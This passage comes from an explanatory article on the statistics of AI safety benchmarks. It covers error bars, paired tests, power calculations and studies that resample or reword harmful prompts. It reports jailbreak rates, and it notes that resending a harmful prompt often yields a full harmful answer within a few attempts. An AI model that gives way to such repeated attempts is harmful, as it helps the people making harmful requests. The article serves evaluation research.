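The first term does not depend on K. For the 14 models in Zhou and colleagues' summary figures, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval for new problems by a median of only 14%, and by 23% at most. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs, so there was little noise for repeats to remove. Repeats would probably help more at a higher temperature.

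They also calculated how to divide a budget between new problems and repeats. The best number of repeats is the square root of (seed variance × cost of a new problem) / (variance between problems × cost of one response). With their data, repeating becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 responses, and five repeats are optimal when it costs roughly 70 to 90 responses. A tester still needs two or three runs to estimate the seed noise at all.

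When a single token settles the answer, as in some multiple-choice tests, Miller recommends using the probability the model assigns to the correct token. This removes the seed term without repeats. It does not work for the phishing email in the first section, because the judge needs the whole response.

### 97% against 98%

To compare two models from their published scores alone, a reader can combine the standard errors:

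SE(gap) = √(SE²_X + SE²_Y)

If model X scores 97% and model Y scores 98% on 400 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points. The 95% interval for Y's lead runs from −1.2 to 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with X being the safer model.

This calculation ignores the fact that both models received the same prompts. If some prompts are difficult for both, part of the noise affects both scores in the same direction and cancels out in the gap. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, with a standard error calculated from the differences on each prompt. The result is the same as

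SE²(paired) = SE²_X + SE²_Y − 2 × SE_X × SE_Y × correlation

where the correlation is between the two models' scores on individual prompts. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular tests.

Suppose X's 12 failures and Y's 8 include 6 prompts on which both fail:

| | Y safe | Y unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **X safe** | 386 | 2 |
| **X unsafe** | 6 | 6 |

The correlation is then 0.60, and the standard error of the gap falls from 1.1 to 0.7 points. The interval is narrower, from −0.4 to 2.4 points, but it still includes zero.

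With so few failures, the exact version of McNemar's test is more reliable than a formula that assumes a normal distribution. The 392 prompts on which the models agree do not help to decide which one is safer. If the models were equally safe, each of the other 8 prompts would be equally likely to favour either one. Two equally safe models would therefore produce a split of 6 to 2 or more uneven, in either direction, with probability 74/256, which gives a *p-value* of 0.29. For small tests, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, prefers a less cautious version, the mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.18 here.

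The one-point lead would not be statistically significant even if the failures of X and Y overlapped as much as possible. If X had failed on all 8 of the prompts that Y failed on, X's other 4 failures would all favour Y, but four coin tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time. The exact test needs at least a 6–0 split to reach the usual 5% level, which is a gap of 1.5 points on 400 prompts.

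A paired test requires the label of every response, which testers do not always keep. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compared two runs of one test as if they were unrelated, because nobody had saved the judge's decisions on individual questions in the first run. Pairing also does not correct for related prompts. If X's 6 separate failures are six wordings of one request, they are closer to one coin toss than to six, and the true p-value is higher than 0.29. Miller gives a clustered version of the paired formula for such cases.

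### How many prompts a one-point gap requires

*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Miller calculates the number of prompts needed as

n = (z_α + z_β)² × (ω² + σ²_X/K_X + σ²_Y/K_Y) / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect, ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference between the models' true safe rates, σ² is each model's average seed variance, and K is each model's number of repeats. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, so the first factor is about 7.85.

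For an unpaired test of 97% against 98%, the middle factor is 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0487. Dividing by 0.01² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 3,800 prompts per model. With the overlap in the table above, a paired test needs about 1,560 prompts. The 400 prompts in the example would give a paired test 80% power only for gaps of about 2 points or more.

In one of Miller's examples, a test needs 969 questions to detect a gap of 3 points, and he suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000. Repeating each question helps more when seed noise is large. In another example, with 198 questions and very noisy answers, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The next calculation assumes that X and Y have little seed noise to remove.

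### How five seeds can make the same gap significant

Suppose X always fails on 11 of the 400 prompts and has a 50% chance of failing on 2 others. Y always fails on 7 and has a 50% chance of failing on 2 others. X and Y both always fail on 6 of the same prompts, and the 4 uncertain prompts are all different. On average, this gives the counts in the table above, with 12 failures for X, 8 for Y and 6 in common.

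A tester runs models X and Y with five seeds each. X fails 12, 12, 11, 13 and 12 times, and Y fails 8, 7, 8, 9 and 8 times. Their average scores are 97% and 98%, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.18 points. A *t-test*, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread of the values behind them, gives a p-value of about 0.00002.

The same models can therefore produce very different margins of error, depending on the calculation:

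| Calculation | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for Y's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run each | 1.1 points | −1.2 to 3.2 points |
| Paired by prompt, one run each | 0.7 points | −0.4 to 2.4 points |
| Paired by prompt, average of five runs | 0.7 points | −0.3 to 2.3 points |
| All 2,000 responses per model treated as independent | 0.5 points | 0.0 to 2.0 points |
| t-test on five run scores | 0.1 points | 0.7 to 1.3 points |

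The t-test is correct that Y averages four fewer failures per run than X on these 400 prompts, and another five seeds would almost certainly show the same lead. But the t-test treats the runs as its sample, and every run contains the same prompts. Most of the lead comes from 5 prompts that only X always fails, offset by 1 that only Y always fails. Another 400 prompts could easily contain three of each kind. Running a hundred seeds would shrink the t-test's standard error to about 0.025 points, but the paired standard error would stay near 0.66.

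Treating the 2,000 responses as independent, the mistake Zhou and colleagues measured, is just enough to make the gap statistically significant here. The p-value is 0.04, and the lower end of the interval is slightly above zero.

A paper can avoid the confusion by reporting both the spread between runs and the error from sampling the test items. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) does this for its five-run averages, and neither error was always larger than the other.

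Another option is a *mixed model*, a regression that gives each prompt its own level of difficulty to separate differences between prompts from noise within each prompt. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses mixed models to analyze repeated responses to two safety benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench. NIST applied mixed models to results from 22 AI models and often got narrower intervals for the wider population than with simple averages. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which the tester can check.

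### Small tests and scores near 100%

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values roughly follows a normal distribution. Bowyer and colleagues accept the method for tests with thousands of items but show that it fails on small ones. They simulated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, where the true score was known, and counted how often each type of interval contained it. The usual intervals were too narrow and contained the true score less often than they should have. Intervals from the *bootstrap*, which estimates error by repeatedly resampling the test's own results, had the same problem.

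The same happened when they compared two models, with or without pairing, and when the questions came in groups. With few groups, even Miller's clustered formula gave intervals that were too narrow.

The usual formula for error bars fails visibly when scores are near 100%. It estimates noise from the observed score, so a perfect score has a standard error of zero. On a 20-question test of tool use, it gave some models no error bar and others a bar that extended above 100%.

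For safety scores, 400 prompts are not enough to avoid the problem. With one to three failures, the upper end of the interval lies above 100%. A model with a true safe rate of 99.5% has no failures in 13% of such tests, and the interval then shrinks to a single wrong value, 100%. Across all such tests of this model, the 95% interval contains the true rate only about 86% of the time. The number of failures matters more than the number of prompts, and a very safe model may fail only two or three times.

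Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacement intervals for a single score. The *Wilson interval* contains the true rates that are compatible with the observed score, given the noise each rate would produce. A perfect score therefore no longer implies zero noise. The interval is 94.8–98.3% for X and 96.1–99.0% for Y. The *Bayesian interval* comes from assuming that every true rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then updating on the data. After S safe responses to n prompts, this gives a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

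The simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, since the true scores were drawn from the same distribution that the method assumes. When they came from a different distribution, the method's intervals were generally still no worse than the usual ones.

Arawjo tested more methods on small samples and agrees about the Wilson interval and the bootstrap. He strongly advises against using the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items. But he found that Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for paired yes/no labels gets worse beyond about 125 items. He prefers the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of the two counts of disagreements and then applies a formula similar to Miller's. For X and Y, this interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5 points, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

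A model with no failures on 400 prompts could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.75%, the one-sided 95% upper limit. If a model's failure rate is q, the probability of no failures on 400 independent requests is (1 − q)⁴⁰⁰, which is about 5% when q is 0.75%. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation of the limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, at 0.92% by the exact method and 0.95% by Wilson's. A failure rate of 0.75% would mean 7,500 unsafe responses per million harmful requests.

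Repeating the 400 prompts five times without a failure does not lower the limit to 0.15% for new requests, because the model may fail every time on a kind of request that the benchmark does not include.

### Error bars and non-significant results

Many charts show bars of one standard error on either side of the score, and readers mistake them for 95% confidence intervals. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo explains that such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time. When two of these bars are equally long and just touch, the p-value in an unpaired comparison is about 0.16, so two scores may differ only by chance even if there is a visible space between their bars.

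He also found that AI companies often fail to label their error bars properly. Scale AI labels the bars on its leaderboard only as a "range". Anthropic said some of its bars came from bootstrap sampling "within problems", but not whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. If Anthropic resampled only within problems, the bars also leave out the error from the choice of problems. The only report he found with clearly labeled 95% intervals was from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

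The opposite mistake is to conclude that two scores don't differ because their 95% intervals overlap. If the intervals are equally long and just touch, an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.006. The difference can still be significant at the 5% level when the intervals overlap by more than half the distance from the average to the end of an interval.

Pairing results by prompt can widen the discrepancy between checking whether the intervals overlap and testing the gap itself. Suppose model Z fails on 4 of the 400 prompts, and X fails on the same 4 and 8 others. The Wilson intervals overlap, at 94.8–98.3% for X and 97.5–99.6% for Z. But Z passes all 8 prompts on which the models differ, which gives a p-value of 0.008 in the exact test. Readers need the interval for the gap, which they cannot work out from two separate bars.

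A non-significant result also does not show that two models are equally safe. The paired interval for X and Y runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points, so the true lead could be zero, or it could be 2 points, in which case X might fail two or three times as often as Y. *AMLworld-Compact* makes the same point about models that score close to its baseline, saying that this "does not imply equality".

A tester can support a claim of equality with an *equivalence test*. The tester chooses a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice, and then checks whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. At the 5% level, the 90% interval for the gap must lie entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

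For X and Y, the 90% interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points. With a margin of 1 point, or even 2, the test does not show that the models are equivalent. The earlier test did not show that they differ either, so 400 prompts are too few to tell. With a margin of 3 points they would count as equivalent, but so would models scoring 97% and 94%, even though the second fails twice as often. The tester should therefore set the margin before seeing the results and express it in failures as well as points. If two models are equally safe and disagree on 2% of prompts, it takes about 1,700 prompts to show equivalence within 1 point with 80% power.

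*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models, uses a Bayesian version of this idea. For results that show no effect, it reports the probability that the true effect lies within a range small enough to treat as zero. A simpler option is to state the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. Zhou and colleagues note that with 99 problems they could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 5 points between their two prompt templates, and they do not claim that the template has no effect.

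## Experiments that repeat the same prompts

The models compared in the last two sections were invented, so their safe rates were known. Several studies have repeated prompts on real models and compared the labels.

### Twenty responses to each of 876 prompts

The 876 prompts in Larsen's study came from HarmBench (385) and AdvBench (491), another public collection of harmful requests. He used the plain requests, without the strings of odd characters that attackers sometimes append. With five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), the four models gave 70,080 responses in total. The figures here come from the October 2026 version of his study and, unless noted otherwise, use the labels of one judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

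Larsen's *Safety Stability Index* is the share of a prompt's 20 responses that have the most common label (refusal, partial answer or full answer). One request for copyrighted material got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. The index is 1 when all the labels match and can fall to about a third. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, which means fewer than 16 of the 20 responses share a label. Like the flip rate, the index doesn't depend on which label is most common.

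| Model | Flip rate, all 20 settings | Flip rate, 5 seeds at temperature 0 | Flip rate, 5 seeds at temperature 1 | Mean stability index | Responses refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 0.965 | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 0.944 | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 0.938 | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 0.938 | 92.5% |

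Over all 20 settings, 18% to 28% of prompts flipped. Most benchmarks keep the temperature fixed, so the five-seed columns are more relevant to them. The flip rate in those columns averages 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. In many of the flips, only one label differs from the rest. Only 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model, fall below Larsen's threshold of 0.8.

These flips would hardly have changed the total score. Five yes/no labels for the same prompt have a sample variance of at most 0.3, or zero if the prompt never flips. Since 23.6% of Llama's prompts flipped at temperature 1, the estimated standard deviation of its refusal rate across seeds is at most √(0.236 × 0.3 / 876), or 0.9 percentage points.

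### The steadiest model refused least

Gemma was the most stable of the four models but refused the smallest share of requests, 78.5%. Qwen3 refused the most, 92.5%, and tied with Qwen 2.5 for the lowest mean index. Most of Gemma's and Qwen3's other responses were partial answers, but Gemma answered in full about 7% of the time and Qwen3 about 1%. A developer selecting for low variation would have ended up with the model that helped most often with harmful requests.

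A ceiling effect cannot explain Gemma's stability, because a refusal rate of 78.5% leaves more room for random flips than one of 92.5%. Gemma repeatedly gave partial or full answers to the same prompts. While 21.5% of its responses were not refusals, only 3.5% differed from the most common label for their prompt. A partial or full answer must therefore have been Gemma's usual response to at least 18% of the prompts.

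Larsen warns that four models are too few to establish a link between stability and refusal. Within each model, he found that prompts with more full answers were less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70, and he concludes that models respond inconsistently to borderline requests. Part of that correlation comes from how the index is calculated. A prompt that gets no full answers in 20 responses usually gets 20 refusals, which gives an index of 1. Full answers are rare overall, so a prompt that gets a few of them usually gets other labels too, which lowers the index.

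Copyright requests were by far the least stable. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 copyright requests, with a mean index of 0.568. He classed 89.3% of them as unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. The models answered 45.9% of the copyright requests in full. Larsen attributes the instability to the models' uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. The judge may also be uncertain, since it has to decide whether a few lines of a song count as partial help.

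The keyword sorting is rough. The percentages for copyright, hacking and misinformation imply about 132 unstable prompts, more than Larsen reports in total for any of the models, so some prompts probably fall into two categories. Still, the instability is concentrated enough to affect how an average should be read, because the same models would look much steadier on a benchmark without copyright requests.

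### What a single run gets wrong

Larsen also measured how often a single response gets the same label as most of the 20 responses. For Llama, this time with the larger Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the rate was 92.5%. When he fixed the temperature and took the majority over five seeds, it was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. He recommends at least three responses per prompt when temperatures are pooled and more for a stricter standard, because at temperature 1 three responses match the majority only 94.8% of the time.

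These percentages are the stability index again, not a separate test of single runs. If 11 of 20 responses share the most common label, a response picked at random has that label with probability 11/20. The figures are somewhat too high because the response being tested also counts toward the majority. On a prompt with a safe rate of 50%, a new response would match an existing majority half the time, while one of the five responses used to determine the majority would match it 69% of the time.

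Whether 92.5% is good enough depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester can estimate the average safety score without every prompt getting its usual label, because the mistakes go in both directions and one run is an unbiased estimate of the average over many runs. Listing the prompts that a model fails on does require repeats, because a single run at an ordinary temperature would wrongly include some prompts and miss others by chance.

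Someone trying to get a harmful answer from a model can also send the same prompt repeatedly. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of a prompt and a model, Larsen saw at least one full answer among the 20 responses. For these 454, the median expected number of attempts needed to get a full answer was two, and 69% gave one within five. This estimate excludes combinations where the model never gave a full answer, and it pools responses from four temperatures, a setting that users of ordinary chatbots usually cannot change.

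### Variation at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the seed should have no effect, yet between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts still flipped. Larsen ran the models in batches, without the settings that force identical arithmetic, so the likely cause is the rounding differences mentioned in the first section. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts diverge from there.

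Almost all of Llama's flips occurred on prompts where the text of its responses varied. Its five responses were identical for 643 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on only one of these. The text varied for the other 233 prompts, and about a fifth of them flipped.

The judge may matter more for Qwen 2.5. It caused at least 9 of the 81 flips at temperature 0, but Larsen could check this only on the 154 prompts with identical responses. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would have produced about 51 flips by itself, well over half of the total. This estimate is rough because the other prompts may not resemble those 154. Larsen could not make the same check for Gemma or Qwen3. The judge ran at temperature 1, and a tester could reduce this noise by setting it to 0.

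Changing the judge also changed the main results. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate across the 20 settings was 32% instead of 27.3%. When Larsen kept only the responses that both judges labeled the same way, the combined flip rate for Llama and Qwen 2.5 fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He cautions against treating this drop as judge noise, because the filter also removes borderline responses that reflect real variation in the model's behavior.

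All four models are small, and every prompt was a direct request. Larger models or cleverly disguised requests could give quite different flip rates.

### Repeats after fine-tuning

Developers often adapt small models like these through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower set of data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, by Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada, tested whether this makes safety scores less repeatable. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two sets of about 14,600 ordinary instructions and answers, with the safety-related questions already removed. They then sent each model SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests five times at temperature 0.7.

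The range between the lowest and highest of the five scores was generally wider for the fine-tuned models than for the originals, though the paper shows these ranges only as bands in a chart. Fine-tuning also raised the share of harmful responses, and scores can vary more between seeds as they move away from 0, so the decisions on individual prompts may not have become more random to the same degree. Some responses to the same prompt still differed sharply. For example, when asked for the meanest thing to say about Chinese and Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user in one response and wrote xenophobic abuse in another.

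A larger range in the same paper comes from changing the training seed. After four passes through the training data, the harmful share for one type of Llama model lay between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the seed. Each training seed produces a different model, so this range doesn't measure how repeatable any one model's score is. At harmful shares this high, random sampling of responses would give scores on 440 prompts a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five such scores would typically span less than 5 points. The nine-point range is the most extreme in the paper, so luck may have contributed to it. But the scores also differed between training seeds at temperature 0, where sampling has almost no effect.

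Five runs of one trained model are not enough to support a developer's claim that a new training method makes models safer, because the method might produce a noticeably different model next time.

### A hundred responses per prompt

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used more repeats. Its method comes from engineering, where manufacturers run a component under stress until faults appear. The test used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Four models responded to each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. For comparison, Broadwater also ran a shallow test with three responses per prompt at temperature 0.

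Two models looked almost equally safe in the shallow test. Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.989, on a scale where 1 is best. With 100 responses per prompt, Gemma failed in 19.5% of responses and GPT-OSS in 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that repeated sampling reveals differences that shallow tests miss.

The failure rates are useful, but repetition does not explain their contrast with the shallow scores. An average over three responses per prompt is less precise than one over 100, but it has the same expected value. Grading explains part of the contrast, because the shallow score gives half a point to a response that neither clearly refuses nor gives harmful help, while the failure rate counts it as a complete failure. Applying the shallow grades to the labels from the 100 repeats gives 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS, which are still 10 and 6.5 points below their shallow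 scores. With three responses to each of 90 prompts, the standard error from sampling is at most about 1.7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for these gaps, and something else must have differed between the two tests.

Broadwater also reports that, for every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower with more repeats. This is expected for the same reason that flip rates rise.

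The size of the gap between the two models depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Responses counted as failures | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful, or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful, no clear refusal, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, which is rarely dangerous. Gemma's were mostly responses that discussed a harmful request without explicitly declining it. Under the judge's instructions, even a safe, academic discussion of such a request counted as a failure if it didn't include a refusal.

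Temperature affected the failure rate less than Larsen's flip rates would suggest. Three of the models failed about equally often at all three temperatures, and GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Larsen also found the fewest full answers at temperature 1, possibly because the text became less coherent. Higher temperatures can make individual decisions less predictable without making the model less safe on average.

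Broadwater found that estimates settled after roughly 20 to 50 responses per prompt. For a set of 225 prompts, 50 responses each would have cost about $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three responses each. Broadwater also predicted incidents by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, which gives about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. This assumes that all the queries resemble these 90 prompts. Most people do not ask a chatbot for help with fraud or weapons, so the rate in ordinary use would be far lower.

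### Small differences in the total and larger ones underneath

The clearest comparison between a stable overall score and unstable individual decisions comes from a study of commercial models. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They ran most of the models in four configurations and collected ten responses to every prompt in each configuration, about 1.9 million responses in all. They report the *jailbreak rate*, which is the share of responses that are unsafe, so a lower rate is safer.

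The configurations differ in temperature (0.4, 0.7, 1 or 1.3) and *top-p* as well as in seed. Top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. The spread across configurations therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, although in both cases a steady total score could hide changes in the individual results.

For each model, Zhang and colleagues report the spread in the overall jailbreak rate across its configurations and how well the configurations agree on individual items. They measure this agreement with *Fleiss' kappa*, which extends the chance-corrected agreement described earlier to any number of raters. Here, the raters are the configurations of one model. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

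| Model | Spread in jailbreak rate | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.26 points | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.29 points | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 points | 0.48 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 1.46 points | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 2.51 points | 0.55 |

Across all 16 models, the spread ranges from 0.26 to 2.51 points and kappa from 0.48 to 0.76, with a median kappa of 0.59. When failures are rare, kappa is close to the chance that a prompt which fails in one configuration also fails in another. The exact chance is κ + (1 − κ)m, where m is the jailbreak rate. DeepSeek's rate is about 3%, so the chance is about 62%. Nearly four in ten of the failures in one configuration would therefore be safe responses in another, yet the total differs by less than a third of a point.

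For these 16 models, the spread is also a poor guide to which ones decide more consistently. Claude 3 Haiku has the smallest spread but the second-lowest kappa, while Grok 4.1 Fast has the highest kappa but the third-largest spread. The rank correlation between spread and kappa is about 0.1, so ranking these models' consistency by spread would be little better than guessing. With only 16 models, the true correlation remains very uncertain.

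Some of the disagreement comes from the changes in settings. The median kappa was 0.66 between the two configurations with the lowest temperatures and 0.55 between the configurations at 0.7 and 1.3. Even the two closest configurations were far from perfect agreement, and some of their disagreement would probably have appeared between two runs with identical settings.

Zhang and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that a model's configurations mostly share a core safety profile. They used a statistical model to estimate each configuration's general tendency to respond safely. These estimates differed about ten times as much between models with similar jailbreak rates as between configurations of the same model. This is compatible with the low kappas, which measure agreement on the particular prompts that a model fails on.

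They also found a pattern similar to Larsen's result for Gemma and Qwen3. Models that tended to respond more safely gave *less* certain responses over the ten repeats, with a correlation of 0.59, whereas the Grok models failed more consistently.

### Moderation classifiers

A moderation classifier flags or passes a piece of text instead of writing a response, and it often does so by producing a single label. If the software always picks the most likely label, five runs will normally give identical scores. The resulting standard deviation of zero shows only how the software picks labels.

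Zero deviation between runs also cannot show that one classifier is significantly better than another. The t-test on run scores ignores the error from the choice of texts, so with zero deviation it would make any gap infinitely significant, even if one classifier got just one more text right out of 2,200.

*Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a test set of that size, with 2,200 examples labeled by people. It introduces two classifiers for the working notes that reasoning models write before their answers. The larger one reached an F1 score of 91.8%, against about 76% for GPT-4o and 56% for LlamaGuard-4. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are really harmful with the share of harmful texts that get flagged. On 2,200 texts, a score near 90% has a standard error of somewhat under one point, so leads of 16 and 36 points are convincing even without repeated runs. A one-point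 lead would not be convincing, even if the scores varied little over five runs.

In a pilot study, Li and colleagues also showed how much a classifier's performance can depend on the kind of text. LlamaGuard-1's F1 score was 42.1% on the answers of the model Grok-3 and 6.9% on that model's working notes. Repeating the test on only the answers or only the notes would not have revealed this difference.

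*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines about 1,400 texts from seven collections, roughly half harmful and half benign, and asks each model to choose between "flag" and "do not flag". Hu repeated 25 combinations of a model and a collection with three seeds, always taking the most likely verdict. The standard deviation of the error rate across seeds was at most 1.2 points, and the median was zero. These verdicts varied less than the refusals Larsen measured at temperature 0, probably because choosing between two options leaves little room for small rounding differences to build up.

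The steady verdicts were often wrong, and wrong in opposite directions:

| Model | Benign texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 10% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% |

Hu infers from the small deviations across repeats with different seeds that the seed does not explain these error patterns. Llama missed few harmful texts because it flagged almost everything, so on a test with only harmful texts it would have looked about as good as Gemma, the best model in the table.

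A platform that replaced Llama with OLMo would see very different moderation of the same posts. Llama flagged 85% of the benign texts and OLMo flagged 10%, so they disagreed on at least 75% of them. They also disagreed on at least 46% of the harmful texts. Across both sets, they disagreed on at least 60% of the texts, although each model would have repeated nearly all of its own verdicts if run again.

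## Experiments that change the prompt

Repeating a prompt cannot show how a model responds when the prompt changes. Scores can vary between prompts because the prompts make different requests or because they word the same request differently. Only variation caused by wording is always a fault in the model.

XSTest contains 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones. A model that handles every request correctly has a refusal rate of 0% on each harmless request and 100% on each harmful one. The standard deviation of these rates is almost 50 points, close to the maximum possible, even though the model makes no mistakes.

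Differences in scores between distinct requests are evidence of inconsistency only if the policy requires the same decision on all of them. Rewordings that keep a request's meaning always call for the same decision.

### Prompt difficulty and model safety

Even among requests that a model should refuse, some lead to unsafe responses far more often than others. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, describes this with one number for each model and two for each prompt. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied it to six safety benchmarks. In their version, the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt is

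P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's safety, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is its *discrimination*, or how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of responding safely to a prompt with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and a 27% chance if the difficulty is 2. With a discrimination of 3, the chances are 95% and 5%.

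A model with a fixed level of safety can therefore have very different safe rates on different prompts. The size of these differences depends on the mix of prompt difficulties in the benchmark, so the spread across prompts is not comparable between benchmarks.

The data contain only one label for each model-prompt pair. A fitted probability of 50% could therefore mean that each model at that level of safety responds safely to the prompt half the time, or that half of the models always do and half never do. Distinguishing these possibilities would require running each model on the same prompt several times.

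On all six benchmarks, θ ranked the models almost exactly as the ordinary safety score did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. Spagliardi and colleagues see θ's advantage in distinguishing models with high safety scores. On a set of 1,000 prompts from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

However, the estimate of θ is also least precise there. The information a prompt provides about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is close to zero when a model almost always responds safely. If all 1,000 prompts had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, the standard error of θ would be about 0.16 for a model that scores 95.7% and 1.0 for one that scores 99.9%. The second model fails on a single prompt, so one more failure would change its estimate a lot.

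The researchers also used the fitted values to choose the most informative prompts for each model. On AIR-Bench 2024, six prompts per model were enough to produce rankings of ten new models that had an average correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all 5,694 prompts. This greatly reduces the work of testing, but a correlation that high doesn't show that the short test puts models with close scores in the right order. If a short test swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down to tenth, its correlation with the full ranking would still be 0.94.

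Spagliardi and colleagues caution that a prompt's difficulty and discrimination apply only to the set of models they tested. They also note that safety may not be a single trait. One value of θ could not describe a model that is safe in English and unsafe in Swahili.

### How to measure the effect of wording

Suppose a benchmark has 100 harmful requests, each written in four wordings. Model R refuses 75 of the requests in every wording and answers the other 25 in every wording. Model S answers each request in exactly one wording and refuses it in the other three. The wording it answers varies by request, so that it answers 25 requests in each wording.

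Rewording a request never changes R's decision, but every request has a wording that changes S's. Comparing scores across the four wordings doesn't reveal this difference, because both models score 75% on each one. The standard deviation across all 400 prompts doesn't reveal it either, because it is 43 points for both models.

To see the difference, the tester has to calculate the spread within each request first and only then average over requests:

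within-request variance = mean over requests of [Σ(qᵢⱼ − q̄ᵢ)² / (W − 1)]

Here qᵢⱼ is the safe rate on request i in wording j, q̄ᵢ is the average for that request, and W is the number of wordings. The square root of this variance is zero for R and 50 points for S. If each safe rate comes from only a few repeats, some of the variance is seed noise. The tester should subtract that noise, as with dispersion across prompts.

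*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) uses a similar measure. It calculates the share of all pairs of answers to the same question that agree, then averages this share over all questions. R would get 100% and S 50%. For yes/no labels, the share of pairs that disagree is exactly twice the within-request variance.

Across rewordings of the instructions for a set of mathematics problems, Mistral Large's accuracy varied by no more than 3.2 points, but only 69.7% of pairs of answers to the same problem agreed. Some of this disagreement comes from one wrong answer replacing another. That cannot happen when the only labels are safe and unsafe, so the contrast between stable scores and inconsistent answers may be smaller in safety tests.

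All of this assumes the wordings are equivalent. People who have not seen the model's responses should check each rewording, and the tester should drop any that changes the request or the decision the policy requires. The answer format needs checking too. One of the ten instructions in *SCORE* told models to reply with only one letter, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell so sharply that Nalbandyan and colleagues left that instruction out of their further analysis.

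An average over all requests can also hide a few topics where results vary widely, so it helps to report the figure by topic as well. In Larsen's repeated tests, for example, results for copyright requests were far less stable than for the rest.

### Fifteen instructions for the same image

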